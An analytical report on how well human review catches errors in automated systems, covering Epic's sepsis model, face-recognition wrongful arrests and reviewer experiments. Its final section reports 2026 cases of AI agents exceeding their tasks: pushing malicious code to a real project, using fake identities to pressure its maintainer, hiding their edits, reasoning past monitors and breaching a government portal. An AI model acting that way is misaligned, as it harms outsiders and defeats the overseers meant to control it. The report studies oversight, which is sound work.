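In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The study excluded stays in which the model could send live alerts, so its results describe the alerts staff would have received at a threshold of six.

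Such models are usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The model would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Scaled to 1,000 stays and rounded, the results were:

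| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients every time a score exceeded six, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

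About 95% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients. Not having an alert therefore lowered a patient's chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%, which gave staff very little information.

The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics (before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). They were 7% of all sepsis patients, though Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* describes them as 7% of those who lacked timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 860 patients without timely antibiotics, or 21%.

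In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons why Epic's figures differed from his team's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is little help to a clinician who hasn't recognised it.

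Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or visits and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In Houston, where the alerts were live throughout 2023, the system sent no alert for 3,180 of 5,433 sepsis patients. Half of the alerts for the other 2,253 came after sepsis had begun.

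### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

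The second point is fair, but the first doesn't help with missed cases, since raising the threshold can only increase their number. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) tested thresholds from eight to ten. Clinicians had typically ordered antibiotics or a blood culture 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold, and 15% to 21% of sepsis patients never reached it.

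Epic had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced its billing-code definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard based on suspected infection and organ damage.

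*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Two other teams recorded version 2's scores without showing them to staff, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

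| Test | Version | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Boston area | 2 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Boston area | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the teams used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. But version 2 clearly misses fewer cases, though most of its alerts are still false. It also can't score patients reliably at the start of a visit, before their blood count is available. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

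When Version 2 correctly flagged a patient, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first relevant order, depending on the site. Whether this saves lives is less certain. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of Epic's models that showed a potential improvement in patients' outcomes. That study, by Cull and colleagues (2023), associated the alert with 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis, but it relied on billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis.

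Some rival tools have scored higher. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University's health system, in another organisation's emergency departments and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. Emergency departments are easier settings for such models than wards full of very sick patients, so the higher scores do not prove that Sepsis Watch is better. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old model, version 1, and 731 hospitals used version 2.

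### A check on alarms but not on silence

When the alarm sounds, a clinician can examine the patient, order a blood test and decide that sepsis is unlikely. The clinician has independent evidence, the skill to interpret it and the authority to ignore the alert, which meets most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective check. False alarms can still lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but they mainly take up clinicians' time. If each examination takes ten minutes, the 181 alerts in the table take about 30 hours, including more than 26 hours examining patients without sepsis.

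When the score stays below six, no message appears and nobody has to decide anything. The FDA's exemption for clinical software requires that a doctor be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which is impossible if the software hasn't made one. The alarm's influence is therefore contained for false alarms but largely uncontained for missed cases.

A single catch rate would hide this difference. The table contains 159 false alarms and 44 missed cases, or 203 errors in total. If clinicians correct every false alarm but none of the missed cases, their catch rate is 78%, which looks fairly effective even though they catch none of the errors that could kill someone. The functional criterion should therefore give false alarms and missed cases separate catch rates and severity ratings.

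False alarms can also lead to missed cases through alert fatigue, in which staff respond less to alerts because so many are false or tell them what they already know. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that elsewhere doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off. A doctor who dismisses alerts without examining patients no longer checks whether the alerts are right, and may overlook a true one.

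The obvious remedies for alert fatigue tend to make the alarm miss more cases. Raising the threshold does this directly. Many hospitals instead mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm earlier, and the mute then suppressed the correct alert.

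Missed cases are also harder to learn from than false alarms. A nurse who gets ten false alarms in a shift knows something is wrong and can complain, as the Michigan nurses did, but a patient the alarm missed looks like any other patient who became sicker. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that nobody has to file a central report when faulty AI leaves a patient without appropriate care.

A hospital can check for cases the alarm misses by having nurses screen every patient at fixed times, whatever the score. This takes more work than responding to alerts, because 819 patients in the table have no alert and only 181 have one. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients' records after discharge would take less work than screening everyone. At Michigan's rates, 100 such records would contain about five cases of sepsis. The review would come too late to help those patients, but it would let the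 hospital estimate how many cases its alarm misses.

### Whether clinicians would have looked anyway

Doctors and nurses looked for sepsis long before this software existed, so a missed alert may not change a patient's care. Good evidence supports this objection. Without live alerts, Michigan's clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Some of those orders may have been routine, since the most common first order was a blood test for lactate, which doctors also use for other conditions.

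Ordinary care therefore catches some of the cases the model misses, but it fails more often on those cases than on sepsis cases overall. Michigan's clinicians were late with antibiotics for about 34% of all sepsis patients, but for 40% of those without an alert. If the model's misses and the clinicians' delays had been independent, about 580 patients would have had both no alert and late antibiotics, instead of the actual 680 or so. This is the positive covariance that Ghanem warns about, and it is unsurprising here because the model's predictions were partly based on clinicians' own suspicions.

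The patients clinicians overlook may be less ill on average. The review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* (2026) includes a 2024 study by Bosetti in which staff failed to recognise 3,794 of 11,508 sepsis cases. Of the patients they missed, 2.3% died in hospital, compared with 10.4% of those they recognised as having sepsis. The comparison doesn't adjust for how sick the patients were, so it doesn't show that being overlooked is harmless.

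Most validation studies can't show whether clinicians catch the cases an alarm misses, because of how they define sepsis. In Houston, researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, so all 3,180 sepsis patients who had no alert had those orders by definition. If both the alarm and the staff missed a patient with sepsis, such a study would count the lack of an alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

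An alarm that fails to go off does more harm than having no alarm if staff are less watchful because they expect a warning. There is only weak evidence that this happens in sepsis care. Kamran and colleagues warn that if clinicians followed the model, the 80% of cases it failed to flag before treatment might not get timely care, but they did not measure whether clinicians follow it. They also cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner on average when a hospital used the model. Flagged patients could still have been treated faster and the rest more slowly. Evidence from other fields makes the worry plausible, including experiments on automation bias and the simulator studies in which drivers braked later after a period of automated driving.

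A hospital could test for relaxation by comparing how quickly unflagged sepsis patients get antibiotics before and after it switches the alerts on. Even a modest slowdown could cancel out the alarm's benefit. At Michigan, the alarm could have helped at most the 183 flagged patients whose antibiotics were late. If live alerts had made staff complacent enough to cut timely treatment among the 1,709 missed patients from 60% to about 49%, another 183 patients would have received their antibiotics late.

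## Face recognition arrests and experiments on human reviewers

A face recognition match gives police a named person whose alibi they can check before they arrest anyone, whereas a silent sepsis alarm gives staff nothing to check. Detroit police had ten months to check Robert Williams's alibi before they arrested him in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. Several people reviewed the match in that time, but all their evidence came from the match and the video behind it.

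### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The cameras filmed the thief from above, in poor light. Five months later, at a detective's request, the Michigan State Police ran a face recognition search on three stills from the video. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), prepared for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search.

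Such software converts each face into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares the template from the unknown person's picture (the probe image) with those from stored photos and lists the photos with the highest similarity scores. These photos are possible matches, called candidates, and do not establish who the person is. Michigan's system searched about 49 million images, including driving licence and arrest photos, with two algorithms from different companies. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. It returns that number whenever it returns any, apparently no matter how low their scores are.

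One algorithm ranked an expired licence photo of Williams ninth. His current licence photo was also in the database but did not come up, and the other algorithm listed no photo of him. These results should have raised doubts about the match.

The state police examiner then compared faces by eye. In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she testified that she typically checks the first 25 candidates if the probe image is clear and up to 150 if it is not. She writes up only the comparisons that produce a lead. She found several features of Williams's photo consistent with the still, but she rated the still "poor" and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were hidden or unclear. Her supervisor approved the lead four minutes after receiving the two photos.

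The lead report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for Williams, alleges that a detective then put his current licence photo in a line-up with five others. The complaint's allegations never went to trial. A shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but no shop employee took part in the line-up. The detective instead showed the photos to a security contractor who had only watched the video and already knew about the match. She compared the six photos with a still she had brought and picked Williams, repeating the comparison that the software and the examiner had already made.

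The detective's warrant request described the match as a "hit" and did not disclose that the contractor had not witnessed the theft. A sergeant from the timekeeping office approved the request, and then the prosecutor's office and the magistrate approved it without receiving the video. Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Within days, a detective concluded that he was not the man in the video. Nobody had asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

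Having several reviewers gave little protection because they were likely to make the same mistake. Suppose five people each catch half of all wrong matches. If their errors are independent, only one wrong match in 32 gets past all five, but if they all fail on the same cases, half get through.

A line-up can fail in this way even with a real eyewitness. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the victim picked out her photo, which was in the line-up because of a false face recognition match. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argued that the software had found someone who looked very like the suspect, and that police had then placed her photo among those of five people who looked less like the suspect. Large databases make this problem worse. If one photo in 100,000 closely resembles the culprit, a database of 49 million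 images contains 490 such photos.

### Detroit's new rules

In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The city also accepted detailed rules, which are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). They address most of the failures in his case:

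| Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police used the software to find a shoplifter | Searches are only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| One examiner and a supervisor approved the lead | A second examiner must also agree |
| Williams's current photo did not come up | The report must list the probe image's flaws and any other photos of the same person in the database |
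| The person viewing the line-up had not seen the thief and knew of the match | Only eyewitnesses may view a line-up, and nobody may tell them about a match |
| Williams was in the line-up only because of the match | Police need independent evidence before they hold a line-up, and may not use a photo that came from the search |
| A match and a line-up were enough for a warrant | An arrest needs further independent, reliable evidence and the approval of two commanders |

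The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The police also had to audit arrests since 2017 that followed face recognition leads, and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), a machine-written summary.

The requirement for independent evidence is probably the most valuable of these rules. A second examiner looking at the same blurry image may make the same mistake, but phone records or a work schedule could have cleared Williams.

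### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the highest recent count of people wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. It describes Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026, as the fifteenth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. Most of the people arrested were Black, though Dillon is white.

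The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher. In 2024, the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. The known cases show what the police neglected to check, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody has published how many arrests followed correct matches.

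Another Post investigation, in January 2025, covered eight wrongful arrests in which police had not verified alibis or other evidence, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Post found that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people based on a match, without any independent evidence against them.

Police skipped some simple checks. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, and no witness had described the carjacker as pregnant. The detective did not go back to the witnesses to ask about this, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. A judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against the detective in 2025. In a New York case, the suspect was an Amazon delivery driver, but police did not contact Amazon, according to Biometric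 Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*.

Skipping these checks can keep a misidentified person in jail for months. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

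Written rules alone have not prevented such arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating a match only as a lead, but a detective allegedly relied on a match alone when he had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The threat of personal liability may give detectives a stronger reason to investigate than a written policy does.

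### Experiments on reviewers

These arrests are all cases where reviewers failed, so they don't show how often reviewers succeed. Experiments can measure that rate because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

The psychologist David White and colleagues (2015) tested a task much like the Michigan examiner's, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants looked for a person's face in lists of candidates that the system had selected, and made errors on more than half of the lists of adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

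Seeing a machine's answer can mislead experts too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

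Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which 528 people in the United States chose among equally qualified men for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, the participants favoured it too, and when the recommendations were severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's.

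In the largest of these experiments, run by the EU's Joint Research Centre, professionals followed fair recommendations no more often than unfair ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. The researchers randomly gave them no AI, a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

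The professionals rejected much of the advice. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two problems can therefore occur in different settings, and a reviewer who often disagrees with a system can still pass on its bias. The experiment was an online game, so the exact figures may not apply to a real bank, where managers and colleagues also influence decisions.

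The best overall summary is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either when people were better than the AI, but adding a person to an AI that was already better made the results worse than the AI's alone.

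These results are averages, and a check on rare, serious errors can be worth having even if it slightly lowers average accuracy. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers help most when they have information the system lacks.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such findings undermine a common kind of regulation. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because a promise of human review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt software it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human reviewer.

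Williams's case fits this argument closely. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. The department used it on the understanding that detectives would investigate. After the arrest, Craig blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", according to the complaint. If his rough estimate is right, 100 leads would contain 96 innocent people and four culprits. Even detectives who cleared 95% of the innocent people would be left with about five innocent suspects and four guilty ones.

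One reply to Green is that training can improve reviewers, as the specialist facial examiners in David White's experiment suggest, but general training in AI may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of doctors given unaltered advice. If the whole loss came from those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points.

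Adding a second reader is another possible remedy, provided the two readers work separately. Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that pooling the independent judgements of several forensic face examiners made identifications more accurate, and that pairing one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than pairing two examiners. The Michigan supervisor was also a second reader, but was given a conclusion to approve. A blind second reader would get the still and several similar faces, without knowing which one the first examiner had picked.

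The most persuasive evidence that human review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault caused the software to show the wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the scores it should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

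The hotline staff did not know about the fault, but they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. The Dutch benefit reviewers had a file but did not know why the model had selected it. The hotline case shows that Green's first criticism has exceptions, but one fault in one county does not show that such staff would catch every kind of error, and some wrong scores still influenced decisions.

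Green's remedy allows for them. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review, before it adopts an algorithm. His objection is therefore strongest against untested oversight. A measured catch rate might give the public a reason to trust the software, but merely requiring a human to review the result does not.

### How to measure a check

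Airport security services already plant known errors in their screeners' work. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. If reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 83% to 94%. An organisation that plants errors must remove any that reviewers miss before those errors affect someone.

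How often errors are planted matters, because people find rare things harder to spot. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A test in which half of the cases are wrong will therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in a job where errors are rare. Planted errors should also resemble the system's own mistakes. For face recognition, that means using close lookalikes that the software ranks highly, because random strangers are too easy to reject.

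Override rates are cheaper to collect but easy to misread. In each of these invented offices, reviewers override 100 of 10,000 outputs, or 1%:

| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides that fix an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Inaccurate system, passive reviewers | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Accurate system, careless reviewers | 100 | 5 | 5% |

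A low override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch the system's errors. It may mean that the system is nearly always right, that reviewers approve almost everything, or that they override the wrong cases. To find out which, someone has to decide a random sample of cases again, including those where the reviewer accepted the system's output, without seeing that output or the reviewer's decision.

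A very short review time can show that a reviewer isn't checking. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 software-flagged claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer checked properly. An examiner could study the Shinola still for an hour without being able to see the thief's ears, so it is more useful to compare the time a reviewer takes with the time needed to consult independent evidence.

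Appeals reveal errors that every earlier check missed, but only after the harm has begun. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications, 200 people appeal and 120 of them win. The agency made at least 120 mistakes, but neither the share of appeals that succeeded (60%) nor the share of refusals that were reversed (1.2%) is a reliable estimate of its error rate. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and people without money or advice may be less likely to. Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would give a better estimate. A low number of appeals is especially weak evidence of accuracy in face recognition cases, because a defendant who never learns that software picked out his photo has no reason to challenge the match.

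## Capable agents and strong predictors that weaken the checks on them

A check's catch rate is specific to the system being checked, so it may no longer hold when a more capable system replaces that one, even if the reviewers stay the same. This is a strong argument for capability tiers.

Suppose the company with the reviewed coding agent upgrades it. The old agent made errors in 5% of 10,000 changes, and engineers caught 98% of those errors, so ten got through. The new agent makes errors in only 2% of 10,000 changes, but it no longer makes the obvious ones, so engineers catch just 90% and 20 of the 200 errors get through. If the errors are equally severe, the more accurate agent does twice as much harm.

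An agent can also look for a way past the check, which no scoring model does. A check that has stopped every simpler attempt may not stop a more capable agent, so containment depends on the system as well as its surroundings. The argument goes that anyone who rates containment has to estimate capability too, and might as well use capability to set the risk tier.

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran into this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' filters against dangerous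 cyber activity to measure the models' full capabilities. The public cannot buy the models in this configuration.

In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

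In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the conduct severe.

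The maintainer caught the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

AISI's own checks were slower to catch the unsanctioned actions, which began on 25 July. Nobody at the institute noticed them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

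AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had judged that access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This illustrates the argument for capability tiers well, because the access was not new but the models could do much more with it.

Other mistakes contributed. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that earlier models needed this instruction.

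### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes AISI's attempt to find out why the attack happened. The researchers replayed the attack with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, the researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

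When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack after making about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task instead, it carried on with the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

That last instruction worked much better than the facts had, stopping 22 of 25 attacks. It might have worked even better in the prompt, where developers normally put such limits. But a check that fails 12% of the time is a poor safeguard against an agent that may try again. The American military's safety standard ranks procedures and training among the weakest safeguards for people, and a written instruction to an agent seems to belong in the same category.

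Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Its evidence was frequently worthless: for example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof of simulation, although many real programmers use them. All the invalid justifications the researchers found favoured continuing the attack, which they regard as evidence of "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning also makes models harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

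Mythos 5 was the worst case, but there were others. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Anthropic made the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI made the others.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
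|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, so it would have received the highest containment rating if judged by results alone. But its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, and OpenAI's more capable later models attempted deliveries in 7% and 32% of runs. GPT-5.5's rating would have been a poor predictor of Astra's behavior. The comparison is imperfect because Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain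 attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the increase in September.

Capability doesn't explain the whole table. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 made far fewer attempts, which we would not expect from rising capability alone. They were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was testing their behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement.

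A developer can also be wrong about whether a barrier exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One case occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after an initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

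### The Medicare portal

AISI had set its agents a hacking exercise, but an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website in June 2026 had an ordinary research task, to look into medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

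OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI first told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for public tip-offs. Staff there did not notice the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

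In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported his complaint that the company had taken too long to disclose the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

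The harm was apparently small, but OpenAI's checks did little to keep it small. Its review found the breach nearly two months later, too late to stop anything. If the portal had held patient records, the same agent might have retrieved them.

### Testing a check against the system's real ability

In each of these events, an agent's outputs reached real people or computers without an effective check in between, so the events don't refute the functional criterion. Asking its two questions would have drawn attention to AISI's open internet connection and lack of live monitoring, whichever model was running. A capability rating would have been less specific. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the same model could be well contained in one test and badly contained in the next. An assessor who must measure capability therefore still has reason not to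 base risk tiers on it.

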